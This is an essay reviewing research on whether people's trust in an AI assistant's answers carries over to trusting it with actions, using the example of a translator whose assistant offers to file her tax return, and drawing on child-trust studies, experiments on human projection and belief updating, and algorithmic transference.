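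The results for single abilities conflict with those of Fusaro and colleagues, who found that children didn't expect an accurate puppet to be strong. Neither study is large enough to settle whether accuracy alone creates a halo effect in young children. But the second half of the experiment suggests that children who generalise too widely can still match people to tasks when both candidates are good at something.

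Three of the same researchers, Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy, later proposed an explanation in *The Development of Selective Trust* (2018). They argued that children have fast default rules and a slower kind of reasoning that sometimes overrides them. Children trust a single informant by default. In one study, three-year-olds kept following an adult's hints about where an object was hidden even after eight wrong ones. When there are two informants, the default is to trust the better one about everything. Slower reasoning takes over when the defaults give no answer, such as when each informant is good at something different. The researchers predicted that adults would fall back on the same defaults when short of time or busy with something else, but most of their evidence is from children.

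If it holds for adults, the translator can easily follow the default because she has one assistant, with a good record, and nobody to compare it with. If she also had an accountant who took days to reply to questions but had filed her returns without trouble for years, she would have two candidates with different strengths and would be more likely to ask which was good at filing.

Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy also describe an experiment that comes quite close to comparing advice with action. Children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at fixing them. They went to the first to learn a toy's name and to the second to have it repaired. So even young children can separate knowing about a thing from being able to do something with it. However, the experimenters had introduced both skills, whereas the translator has seen her assistant answer questions but has not seen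 it, or anything else, file.

An offer to file is also a promise of future action, and children seem to judge a promise by whether the speaker has kept earlier ones. *Children's Selective Trust in Promises* reports three studies with 264 children. Six-year-olds placed more trust in speakers who had kept an earlier promise. Five-year-olds did the same when the promise was to help someone, and they trusted a person who had kept such a promise over one who had simply helped. After a month of tax questions, the translator has a long record of answers but little or no evidence of kept promises.

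### Adults and machines

Lee and See treated the functional specificity of people's trust in machines as a matter of degree. Highly specific trust follows the capabilities of each function and mode, while less specific trust follows the capabilities of the machine as a whole. The operators of the simulated pasteurisation plant were near the high end of this range, and the people who watched the gauges were nearer the low end. So adults can trust a machine's functions separately, but they don't do so reliably.

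A small study suggests that people distinguish between kinds of question when they consult a chatbot. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 imaginary situations. For each, the students chose whether to seek guidance from an AI chatbot, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. Some situations were factual, such as finding the year the light bulb was invented, and others were emotional or moral, such as wanting revenge on someone. Overall, the students chose an adult 35% of the time and the chatbot 28%. But in a group of nine mostly factual situations, they chose the chatbot 74% of the time, while they mostly chose humans in the other 21.

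Because the students were ranking alternatives, their choices don't necessarily show specific trust. A student who would take a question about revenge to her mother may still think that a chatbot would answer it fairly well. The students were also choosing whom to ask, so the study distinguishes between kinds of advice and doesn't involve letting an AI do anything. The title's claim that distrust of people drives the choice of AI rests on weak statistical models. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the models for three situations in which students favoured AI scored between 0.54 and 0.63.

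A theory from management research suggests why people might judge an AI's actions by a separate standard. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a paper on perceived agency, or how far an AI seems to think, plan and act for itself. The researchers argue that when an AI seems to have little agency, people's trust depends mainly on its designer. When it seems to have a lot, people judge the AI itself and fear betrayal, which feels worse than the failure of a tool. An assistant that starts to act could therefore lose some trust even if its answers are as good as ever. But the features that make it seem to have agency may also make it seem more capable, and the theory doesn't predict which effect would be larger.

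### Signals that cost an AI nothing

All this assumes that people can judge the source well. They learned to do that with other people, and some researchers doubt that the same skills work with chatbots.

*The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) raises the concern that a chatbot can get past people's vigilance without deceiving them. A person who speaks fluently about a complicated subject has usually thought about it, because such fluency is hard without knowledge. A person who patiently attends to someone else's problem is giving up time. Language models can easily produce fluent, patient and attentive text whether or not the content is right. Maynard calls these traits "honest non-signals" because they are real features of the system but don't carry the information they would about a person.

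People discount some signals that are easy to send. When a seller calls a product the best on the market, buyers know that anyone can say so and that the seller wants their money. But a good answer from a chatbot looks as though it took effort, and the chatbot has no visible commission to earn. In Maynard's account, people mostly look for reasons to doubt what they hear and accept it when they find none. They find few such reasons when a source shows no hesitation and has no apparent motive.

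This objection is stronger when combined with Sperber and colleagues' claim that vigilance exists mainly because of deception. If the translator sees no motive for her assistant to mislead her, she lacks the strongest reason to be on guard. She still has to judge its competence, and fluent prose is a misleading guide to that. She may also be wrong about the motive. The assistant has no use for her money, but the company that runs it may charge for filing. The offer to file would then resemble Joan's opinion of a print that Joan is selling, even if the month of free answers didn't.

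Maynard also suggests how this could lead to carry-over. A habit of accepting fluent answers does little harm while the answers are accurate, but the user may keep the habit in areas where they are not. But the paper offers a hypothesis and reports no experiment of its own. It opens with a study of nearly 77,000 people in which persuasive messages written by AI changed attitudes more than human-written ones. This doesn't show that readers had stopped checking, since the AI's messages may have contained better arguments. Maynard grants that much of people's vigilance is learned. People became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may learn to discount a chatbot's fluency too.

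The philosopher P. D. Magnus reached a similar conclusion in *On trusting chatbots* (2025) by examining how people decide whether to believe what they read online. Magnus argues that an expert-sounding style is some evidence of expertise in a person, because people usually pick up the style while learning the subject, whereas a chatbot can write in that style without having the knowledge.

The translator used another of these methods when she checked some of the assistant's answers against official guidance, found them correct, and began to believe answers she hadn't checked. Magnus argues that this works with an ordinary source because it would be a coincidence if the source stopped being reliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended. He denies that the same holds for chatbots. In 2023, ChatGPT could give him a good account of inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in the philosophy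 of science, and then a badly wrong account of the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a closely related but obscure idea. If he is right, a record of good answers is weak evidence even about the next answer, and presumably weaker evidence about an action.

His example comes from ChatGPT 3.5, a very old model now, so it is a poor guide to how suddenly a current assistant becomes unreliable. His point about style holds up better. An assistant that makes fewer mistakes still tends to state them as confidently as everything else, and its user has fewer chances to learn that a confident answer may be wrong.

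### What there is to check when an agent acts

A defender of separate judgement can reply that people don't have to rely on judging the source, because they can still check the content. If the assistant tells the translator that she can deduct all of her rent, and she remembers from the official guidance that she can deduct only the share for the space she uses for work, the two claims conflict however well the assistant puts its answer. People start making such checks very early. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) reviews evidence that 18-month-olds ignored their mothers' signals about whether to go down a slope when it was plainly safe or plainly too steep.

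Magnus accepts that this works for rejecting claims. In one exchange, ChatGPT told him that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis took its name from William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, and a reader who knows no philosophy can see that this is wrong. But a claim that passes the check may still be false. The translator can catch a mistake only if it conflicts with something she knows, and she is asking about tax because she doesn't know much about it.

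She has even less evidence for judging an agent's actions. If the assistant describes what it intends to do, she can check the plan as she would check an answer. If it shows her the completed return, she can look for figures that seem wrong. But if the assistant missed an invoice, nothing on the return will look wrong unless she remembers roughly what she earned. She would get the same message that the return had gone through whether or not it was correct.

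If the assistant files without showing the translator anything, she has no claim to compare with what she knows. According to Sperber and colleagues, people check content as a by-product of understanding what someone has said, so an action that nobody describes wouldn't prompt that check. She would then have to rely only on her judgement of the source, which is the judgement that fluent prose and an apparent lack of motive can most easily distort.

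## The view that some carry-over is a reasonable inference

An employer who hires a bookkeeper because she explained the tax rules well at her interview has probably made a sensible choice. The employer hasn't seen her file a return, but people who understand the rules generally file better returns than people who don't. By the same reasoning, a month of good answers is evidence that should raise the translator's estimate of her assistant's filing at least a little, though it is hard to know by how much.

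### How much one ability reveals about another

Suppose someone tested a large number of AI assistants on answering tax questions (task A) and on filing returns (task B), and gave each a score out of 100 on both. Each set of scores would have an average and a spread, measured as a standard deviation; call the spreads sA and sB. The two sets would also have a correlation, r. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, which means roughly that each set forms a bell curve and a straight line describes how they go together, the best estimate of an assistant's score at B, given its score at A, is:

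expected B = average B + r × (sB/sA) × (A − average A).

If r is 0.4 and the spreads are equal, an assistant that answers questions 20 points better than average should file returns about 8 points better than average (0.4 × 20 = 8). If the average assistant gets 60% of returns right, the translator should expect hers to get 68% right. That is a real improvement, but still far from enough if she requires 90% before delegating.

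The three views of carry-over correspond to different values of r. Someone with a single impression of the assistant acts as though r were close to 1 for any two tasks and adds the full 20 points, while someone who judges answers and actions entirely separately acts as though r were 0. On the third view, r depends on the tasks and is presumably higher between tax questions and tax forms than between tax questions and booking flights. So the translator is not wrong to let her good impression carry over, as long as she uses roughly the right r.

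She could also get other parts of the formula wrong:

- **The average at B.** If she assumes that assistants generally file as well as they answer, she will overrate hers even with the right r.
- **The spreads.** If assistants differ twice as much in filing as in answering, the same 20 points justify an increase of 16.
- **Her estimate of A.** An assistant that is right 80% of the time will still get five answers in a row right about a third of the time, so a handful of checked answers doesn't show that it is nearly perfect.
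- **The average at A.** Only the amount by which her assistant beats the average counts. If almost every assistant now answers ordinary tax questions well, a month of good answers shows that hers is a normal one, and justifies little or no increase.

Even a correct estimate leaves a lot of uncertainty when r is 0.4. If the standard deviation of filing scores is 15 points across all assistants, it is still 13.7 points among assistants that answer equally well.

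A single value of r may not be enough either, since r is probably high for knowing tax law but may be close to 0 for stopping when told to.

### Borrowing the correlation from people

The translator hasn't tested hundreds of assistants, so she has to get her r from somewhere else. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people take it from their experience of other people, a habit they call human projection. When we judge a person's skill in a subject, we tend to assume that the person has some overall level of ability and that each task has some level of difficulty. Failing an easy task is then strong evidence of low ability, and succeeding at a hard one is strong evidence of high ability. Designers of school tests use similar assumptions to score pupils. Projection comes in when someone also assumes that what is hard for people is hard for an AI. Dreyfuss and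 Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × true AI difficulty,

where λ runs from 0 (no projection) to 1 (full projection). Since a single level of ability determines success at every task in the subject, someone who thinks this way is in effect using an r close to 1 within it.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice maths questions from an international school test. They measured each question's difficulty for people by the share of adults who got it wrong, and gave every question to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT got 82% right, but it failed about as many of the easiest questions as of the hardest. Another 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered particular questions correctly, and 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. They earned a bonus for accurate estimates.

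On average, people expected ChatGPT to get 80% of questions right, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, when its actual accuracy was roughly the same at every level of difficulty. Each 10-point rise in a question's difficulty for people lowered estimates by 3.2 points for ChatGPT and 6.6 points for a person. Dreyfuss and Raux think part of this gap arose because people expect machines to be good at maths. Among the most optimistic tenth of those judging humans, estimates fell by 3.5 points for the same rise in difficulty, close to the drop for ChatGPT.

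People also learned from ChatGPT's results as they would from a person's. After seeing it answer one question, they revised their estimate for another, difficult one. The fitted results imply that a success on one of the hardest questions raised the estimate by about 13 points more than a success on one of the easiest. Failures on easy questions lowered it by about 5 points more than failures on hard ones. If the translator reasons this way, a clever answer about an obscure deduction will raise her trust more than ten routine answers. She may then assume that the assistant can do what any bookkeeper finds easy, such as noticing a missing invoice.

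### Making the AI seem less human

In a second experiment, participants decided whether to give questions to an AI or to a random person. "Blue" questions were easy for people, who got 78% of them right, and "green" ones were hard, with 23% right. The AI got 66% of each kind right, so the best policy was to give it only the green questions. Participants assigned 60 questions one at a time and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should answer ten more questions of each colour.

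According to Dreyfuss and Raux's theory, someone who projects fully can never settle on the best policy. Such a person sees the AI beat people on the hard questions, concludes that it has more ability than people do, and infers that it must beat people on the easy questions too. They end up using the AI for every question or for none.

Half the participants met the AI as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other half, the experimenters called it a "black box" and avoided describing it in human terms. Among the 59 people with Morgan, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% of the 58 with the black box. Only 55% of the Morgan group chose the best policy, compared with 73% of the black box group. People expected less of the black box from the start, but the Morgan group was still more likely to give the AI everything after Dreyfuss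 and Raux adjusted for that.

These figures come from the second of two samples. In the first, with 309 people, the black box also reduced the share who gave the AI everything, but it didn't increase the share who chose the best policy. Many of those participants seem to have misjudged which colour was harder for people, so for the second sample the researchers labelled the questions "grade school" and "high school". The gain in good decisions therefore appeared only in the second sample, which had about 60 people in each group.

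The first sample also gives a rough idea of the slope people assume, which is r × (sB/sA) in the formula. Before the 60 questions, people who rated Morgan 10 points higher on easy questions rated it about 4.5 points higher on hard ones. Afterwards, the difference was 2.6 points. For the black box, it fell from 1.5 to 0.7, which is too small to distinguish from zero. These slopes compare different people, some of whom give high ratings in general, so they don't cleanly measure how any one person reasons. But they suggest that both experience and presentation can change the r that people use. Today's chat assistants resemble Morgan much more than the black box.

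### Errors that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey picks each reply from a set of answers that people have already checked, so its advice is sound but sometimes answers the wrong question. One parent who asked which car seat to buy got advice on where in the car to install it. Another got advice on brands of baby food. Both answers were useless, but a person could conceivably make the first mistake.

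In the experiment, 905 parents and would-be parents saw three useful conversations with Dewey and then two useless ones. Half saw more understandable mistakes in the useless conversations, and half saw stranger ones. The stranger mistakes reduced people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more, and their trust by 75% more. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so at least one of them misjudged its accuracy. At the end, participants could take a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the understandable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, but that is only about 15 people and 6 people.

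A later experiment casts some doubt on how much this affects behaviour. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. They bid an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. But they bid almost as much after errors on easy diagrams (23 cents) as after errors on hard ones (25 cents), and the difference could easily be due to chance. In a survey, errors on easy diagrams did lower people's ratings of how useful they find AI more than errors on hard ones. So projection may affect what people say about AI more than what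 they will pay to use it. However, the diagrams had only three to seven boxes, and perhaps none of them seemed hard enough for the contrast to matter.

Dreyfuss and Raux write that projection "could be entirely rational" for a typical user, who knows very little about how an AI works. A user who assumed nothing about how tasks are related would have to learn about each one from scratch, and might take so long that she missed out on a useful tool. How much projection misleads users depends on how closely the AI's strengths match human ones, which varies between models. GPT-4, which Dreyfuss and Raux also tested, got nearly all the easy maths questions right and did slightly worse on the harder ones, as a person would.

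### When explaining and doing come apart

People who can explain something can usually do it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that this is why short exams work. People misunderstand things in a limited number of consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write it wrongly, so a person's correct definition is good evidence that they can write a correct haiku. An AI might define a haiku correctly and still fail to write one correctly.

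One study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. But after giving a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example that met the requirements, and as often when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an alternating rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that they didn't.

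Those models are old, and their failure rates are weak evidence about current assistants, but the argument about people's r doesn't depend on the rates. A user who has learned from dealing with people that a good explanation nearly guarantees good work will overrate any system for which the link is weaker. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) makes the same point more strongly, arguing that AI lacks many of the abilities behind human performance and that our intuitions about how its behaviour generalises between tasks are therefore "dramatically off the mark".

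### From one answer to the next

Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments covered only maths. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise across many subjects, from law and medicine to logic puzzles. They model this with a "human generalisation function", which takes a question, an AI's answer to it and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the AI will answer the second question correctly.

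To measure it, Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly. Then they showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most people didn't change their estimate at all, so the researchers trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and concentrated on those. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 types of task.

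The pilot result counts against the view that trust simply spreads. BERT's predictions suggest that a wrong chemistry answer lowers people's expectations about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom does not raise their expectations about arithmetic. If each person had one level of trust for the whole system, either answer should have changed it a little. People seem to use a different r for different pairs of tasks. However, a single answer is weak evidence, and small changes in trust may have gone unreported. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, which gave people more than one answer, did find carry-over between unrelated tasks.

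Right answers evidently change people's beliefs about other questions too, though less often than wrong answers do. For random pairs of questions, BERT predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief and a 32% chance that a right one would. Both figures may be too high, because Vafa and colleagues had trained BERT on pairs chosen to change minds.

BERT predicted these changes fairly well. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), it scored 0.81, compared with 0.60 for a prediction based only on whether the first answer was right. People therefore generalise in a consistent way, so we can ask how well their generalisations fit a given AI.

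A more capable AI can fit people's expectations less well. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic. A second can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which no person would expect. Suppose a user has ten questions of each kind. She soon learns to give the first model only arithmetic, and gets ten right answers and no wrong ones. She sees the second succeed at multivariable calculus, trusts it with everything, and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer hurts her more than a right one helps, she was better off with the weaker model.

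Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, using BERT to simulate users. When the simulated users relied on any model they thought was more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. When they required 99%, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, though the best model, a small one called Alpaca, scored only 0.392. The scores came from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, so they are weak evidence for the effect in real models. All eight models are long out of date, and no known study has repeated the comparison with current ones.

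In a smaller test, people judged answers from humans and AI systems without knowing which were which. Their predictions about the humans were more accurate, as one would expect if people had learned to generalise from other people. But the test covered only chemistry questions and logic puzzles, and the human answers came from just 15 people.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) uses a mathematical model to explain why an AI can perform so differently on similar tasks. In the model, the AI is reliable near the things it knows and unreliable in the gaps between them, and users can't see where the gaps are. Gans compares this to a bridge with alternating spans of two and eight metres. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long ones. More training shortens every span without making them equal, so even a much better AI remains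 uneven. Answers at one point can still be informative about nearby points in the model. The user's mistake is to assume that an average describes her particular task.

### Generalising about answers is not yet generalising to actions

All of this evidence is seriously limited as a guide to delegation, because nobody in these studies let an AI send, buy or delete anything. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a right answer to one question makes people expect a right answer to another. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's second experiment did "delegate" maths questions, but only in the sense that they earned money if the AI's answer was correct. The studies show that people generalise and roughly how, but people may use a much lower r, or some other standard altogether, when a system offers to act.

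He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) come a little closer in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*. They asked people to make economic choices, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also tended to expect the AI to choose as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. The translator might likewise assume that her assistant would pick the same lawful treatment of a laptop as she would. But the researchers never asked anyone to hand over a decision.

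If people do project human qualities onto agents, they could project more than skill. A bookkeeper who knows tax law also knows not to file a client's return without asking. The translator could take her assistant's good answers as a sign that it, too, will ask before acting, but none of these experiments tested whether people draw that inference.

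## Do beliefs about accuracy move from one task to the next?

If trust spreads between tasks, how well an AI does one task should affect how well people expect it to do another, even when the two have little in common. Shreyan Biswas, Alexander Erlei and Ujwal Gadiraju tested this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They gave people one simulated AI that did three very different tasks and asked them after every answer how accurate they thought it was.

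### One AI with three levels of accuracy

The 240 participants, all American adults, each did three tasks of ten questions, for a total of 7,200 trials. In the first task they judged whether sentences were grammatically correct, in another they planned a one-day travel itinerary, and in another they answered everyday questions about pictures. Biswas and colleagues scripted the AI's answers so that it got 30% of the grammar questions right, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the picture questions. They chose these levels to be easy to tell apart, and didn't try to match any real model. Each participant did the tasks in one of the six possible orders, chosen at random, so each task came first, second and third equally often.

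Before starting a task, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were of doing it correctly and how likely the AI was to get the next question right. On each trial, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer, and their own if they had given one. After that, they rated the AI and themselves again. They could earn a bonus of up to £3 for good performance.

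Biswas and colleagues measured carry-over by comparing each participant's last rating of the AI in one task with their first rating in the next, given before they had seen the AI do anything in the new task. Each participant changed tasks twice, which gave 480 comparisons.

### How far people moved after each answer

At the start of each task, participants also said what they would believe if the AI's next answer turned out right or wrong. These two forecasts show how firmly someone holds a belief. Suppose a participant puts the AI's chance of being right at 75%, and says she would go up to 80% after a right answer and down to 60% after a wrong one. She is reasoning as if she had already seen the AI get three out of four answers right, since another right answer would make it four out of five, and a wrong one three out of five. Someone whose 75% was based on forty imagined answers would move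 by less than two points either way.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then determines how far she should move after each real answer:

change in belief = (f − m)/(n + t).

Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the belief that Bayes' rule gives before that answer, n is the number of imagined answers, and t is the number of real answers so far, including this one. If the AI gets its first question wrong, the belief of the participant in the example should change by (0 − 0.75)/(4 + 1) = −0.15, a drop of 15 points.

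People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required when applied to their own forecasts. The estimate was 0.52 of the full step under the strictest rules for which forecasts to use, and 0.47 to 0.49 under looser ones. Part of this shortfall may be a statistical artefact. The strictest rules discarded inconsistent forecasts and left 3,430 updates, fewer than half of all trials, and random error in the remaining forecasts would also pull the estimate below 1.

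People also seem to learn slowly when they have to pay for an AI's help. In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, bids fell by only 6 cents when the number of errors people had seen the AI make in ten attempts rose from one to five. Someone who expected the AI to keep making errors at the rate she had seen would have lowered her top bid for the 50-cent reward by 20 cents.

When people learn slowly, a mistaken starting belief misleads them for longer. Suppose the participant who begins at 75% is doing the grammar task, where the AI gets three of its ten answers right. If she updated by Bayes' rule, she would finish at 43% (six right out of fourteen, counting the imagined answers). If she moved only half that far, she would finish at about 59%, almost double the AI's real accuracy of 30%.

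### How much belief carried over

People who finished one task with 10 points more belief in the AI started the next with about 3 points more. This estimate comes from Biswas and colleagues' main statistical model, which accounts for differences in participants' general level of belief (slope 0.296). A simpler model that pools all participants gives 4.3 points (slope 0.432).

These slopes don't prove that experience of one task changed what people expected in another. Some people think well of AI in general, or put every slider near the top, so their ratings will be high at the end of one task and at the start of the next whatever the AI does. Such differences were large in this experiment. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general readiness to trust automation went with a starting belief 8.4 points higher. Biswas and colleagues found that the slope remained when they controlled for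 AI literacy and for how much people like to think hard, but they didn't control for readiness to trust, the most obvious factor. In *Bias in the Loop*, where people reviewed suggestions made by an AI, their existing attitudes were the strongest predictor of how well they did, and the accuracy of the AI's early suggestions made no meaningful difference.

Two further results in the appendix help to separate experience from general optimism:

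| What differed by 10 points | Change in starting belief at the next task |
|---|---|
| Final belief in the previous task, everyone pooled | 4.3 points |
| Final belief, allowing for each person's general level | 3.0 points |
| Final belief, comparing each person only with herself | 0.4 points (could be chance) |
| The AI's actual accuracy in the previous task | 0.9 points |

The third row, which removes every stable difference between people, shows almost no carry-over. But with only two changes of task per person, this comparison is biased towards finding too little. Someone might happen to start her second task unusually hopeful. Because beliefs change slowly, she will probably finish it hopeful too. If she then starts the third task at her usual level, a rise in her final belief is followed by a fall in her starting belief. This counts as evidence against carry-over in the analysis, even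 if there was some.

The last row is better evidence because the tasks came in random order. Optimists were no more likely than pessimists to have just seen the AI do well, so general optimism can't explain why people expected more after a more accurate task. Some of the carry-over must come from what they had just seen. But seeing the AI get 90% right on one task instead of 30% raised people's starting belief about its accuracy on the next by only about 5 points.

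This figure is based on what the AI did, while the 3 or 4 points in the first two rows are based on what people believed about it, so they don't conflict. People can only carry over what they have noticed and accepted. When Biswas and colleagues put both measures in one model, people's belief at the end of one task still predicted their belief at the start of the next (0.425), but actual accuracy no longer did (0.018), as one would expect if accuracy works by changing what people believe.

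Even the last row has a weakness, because the AI was always worst at grammar and best at pictures. People may expect more of an AI after watching it interpret photographs than after watching it check sentences, however many answers it gets right. Biswas and colleagues wanted each person to experience all three levels of accuracy, but they could have done that and still varied which task had which level, so that the AI was excellent at grammar for some participants and poor at it for others.

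### From belief to handing over

Participants who believed more strongly in the AI let it answer more often. In the models for this choice, an increase in belief from 0 to 1, the full range of the scale, was associated with an increase of about 1.6 to 1.8 in the log odds of letting the AI answer.

Suppose someone finishes one task with a belief in the AI's accuracy that is 40 points higher than it would otherwise have been. If 3 to 4 of every 10 points carry over, she starts the next task with a belief 12 to 16 points higher. With a coefficient of 1.6 to 1.8 for belief on a 0-to-1 scale, this raises the log odds that she hands the task over by 0.19 to 0.29. If she would have handed over half the time, she now does so about 55% to 57% of the time. The AI's actual accuracy has a smaller effect. Raising it from 30% to 90% adds 5 points of belief at the next task, which raises a 50% chance of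 handing over to about 52%.

The example combines two separate statistical relationships, and the experiment didn't set people's beliefs directly in either, so the example shows only the likely size of the effect. Belief may also have mattered more for some tasks than others. Its coefficient was 2.1 for grammar but about 1.2 for pictures, where people already handed over more often.

The kind of task mattered more than any belief people brought with them. At the same level of belief, the odds of handing the task to the AI were 2.3 times as high for travel planning as for grammar, and 3.2 times as high for pictures. On the grammar task, belief would have to be 45 points higher to raise the odds as much as travel planning did, and 65 points higher to match pictures. Effort may be one reason, since an itinerary takes more work than deciding whether a sentence looks right, which anyone can do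 quickly.

Self-confidence had the opposite effect. When the statistical model included both, a 10-point rise in belief in the AI had about the same effect as a 12-point fall in self-confidence. A translator who has asked an assistant about tax for a month has also learned some tax, so the answers that raise her opinion of the assistant could also make her more inclined to file the return herself.

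*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two choices that researchers have rarely studied together in the same people. In its quiz matches between teams of people and AI agents, players sometimes decided to let an agent answer before knowing what it would say, and sometimes decided what to do with an answer they had already seen. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment made the first kind of choice, because they saw the AI's answer only after choosing. They gave up the chance to check it, as the translator would if she let her assistant file a return unseen. But they handed over only an answer, and a wrong one could cost them only part of a small bonus. If the translator's threshold for filing were 90%, she would still not let the assistant file after her estimate rose from 60% to between 72% and 76%.

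### Should people start afresh with each task?

Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational benchmark, so they count any carry-over as an error. In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs* (2025), the same three researchers call the underlying principle choice independence. There it means that someone who uses an AI in two languages should judge it in each one by how well it performs in that language.

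Ignoring an AI's accuracy on one task when estimating its accuracy on the next is rational only if performance on the two tasks is uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.4 and accuracy varies equally on both tasks, each extra point of accuracy on the first should raise the estimate for the second by 0.4 points. Participants' estimates rose by about that much. They may have made a sensible guess about AI systems in general and applied it to the artificial system in the study.

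The design made that guess wrong, because the AI performed at each accuracy level only once per person. Someone who had just seen 90% could only see 30% or 60% next, an average of 45%. Someone who had just seen 30% would next see 60% or 90%, an average of 75%. Good performance in one task therefore predicted worse performance in the next, which participants had no way of knowing. The experiment can show that people carry beliefs over, but not whether doing so helps or harms them with real assistants.

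The study by Biswas and colleagues also doesn't settle whether trust spreads indiscriminately or people are reasoning from one task to another. If they are reasoning, the effect should weaken as the tasks grow less alike, but the study's main result is a single slope across all pairs of tasks, and none of the tasks were closely related. The pilot by Vafa and colleagues suggests that similarity matters, though participants saw only one answer before being asked to revise their estimate.

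An earlier experiment varied the AI's accuracy without tying it to the type of task. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) let people delegate predictions to an AI in two unrelated tasks. For some participants, the AI made the best possible prediction in both tasks, while for others it made systematic errors in one. Those errors led people to trust the AI less and delegate to it less often in the other task, even though its predictions there were just as good.

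However, the direction of the effect depended on people's own expertise. People using the AI in their area of expertise used it less well after it erred in the other area. But those using it outside their expertise used it better after it erred in the area they knew. A general loss of trust can't explain that improvement. Seeing the AI fail at something they could do themselves may have made the division of labour clearer and led them to leave the AI the part they were bad at.

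### When one algorithm fails

People also carry beliefs from one AI system to another. If a different company's agent offered to file the translator's return, she might trust it because her own assistant's answers had been good.

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024), a short conference paper, describes a survey experiment on whether seeing one algorithm perform badly puts people off unrelated ones. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary, people worked with several algorithms on prediction tasks, and poor performance by one made them less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues suggest that people lose "human-AI collective efficacy", roughly the sense that people and AI can achieve things together. If they are right, one system's failure makes users doubt working with AI in general, as well as that system.

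*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports the largest body of evidence, 13 studies with 3,724 people in total. Participants usually read about a failure by a government algorithm, or an otherwise identical story about a failure by a person. One story, based on a real case, was about a woman with cerebral palsy whose home care Arkansas cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make mistakes in the same kind of work for a different state.

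| Story and participants | Another algorithm will err | Another person will err |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts to home care; online sample | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong benefit payments; nationally representative sample | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| False accusations of fraud; technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Wrong unemployment benefits; online sample | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| The same, after reading that the algorithms (or people) had little in common | 4.64 | 4.45 |

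Longoni and colleagues conclude that people generalise an algorithm's failure more than a person's because they think algorithms are all much the same. In another of their studies, people rated algorithms as more alike than human officials (5.60 against 4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected errors. Knowing more about AI didn't reduce the gap.

None of these comparisons included a group that had read about no failure, so the top four rows could partly reflect a lower opinion of algorithms that people already held. The last two rows deal with this better because both groups who judged an algorithm read about the same failure. Only the description of the systems differed, and people who learned that different contractors had trained them expected fewer errors from the next one. People must therefore have inferred that another algorithm would fail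 too because they supposed the systems were similar.

Similarity should matter even more when the same assistant both answers and acts. Kentucky's and Arkansas's algorithms may share only the word "algorithm", but the translator's assistant has the same name in both jobs and often runs on the same underlying model.

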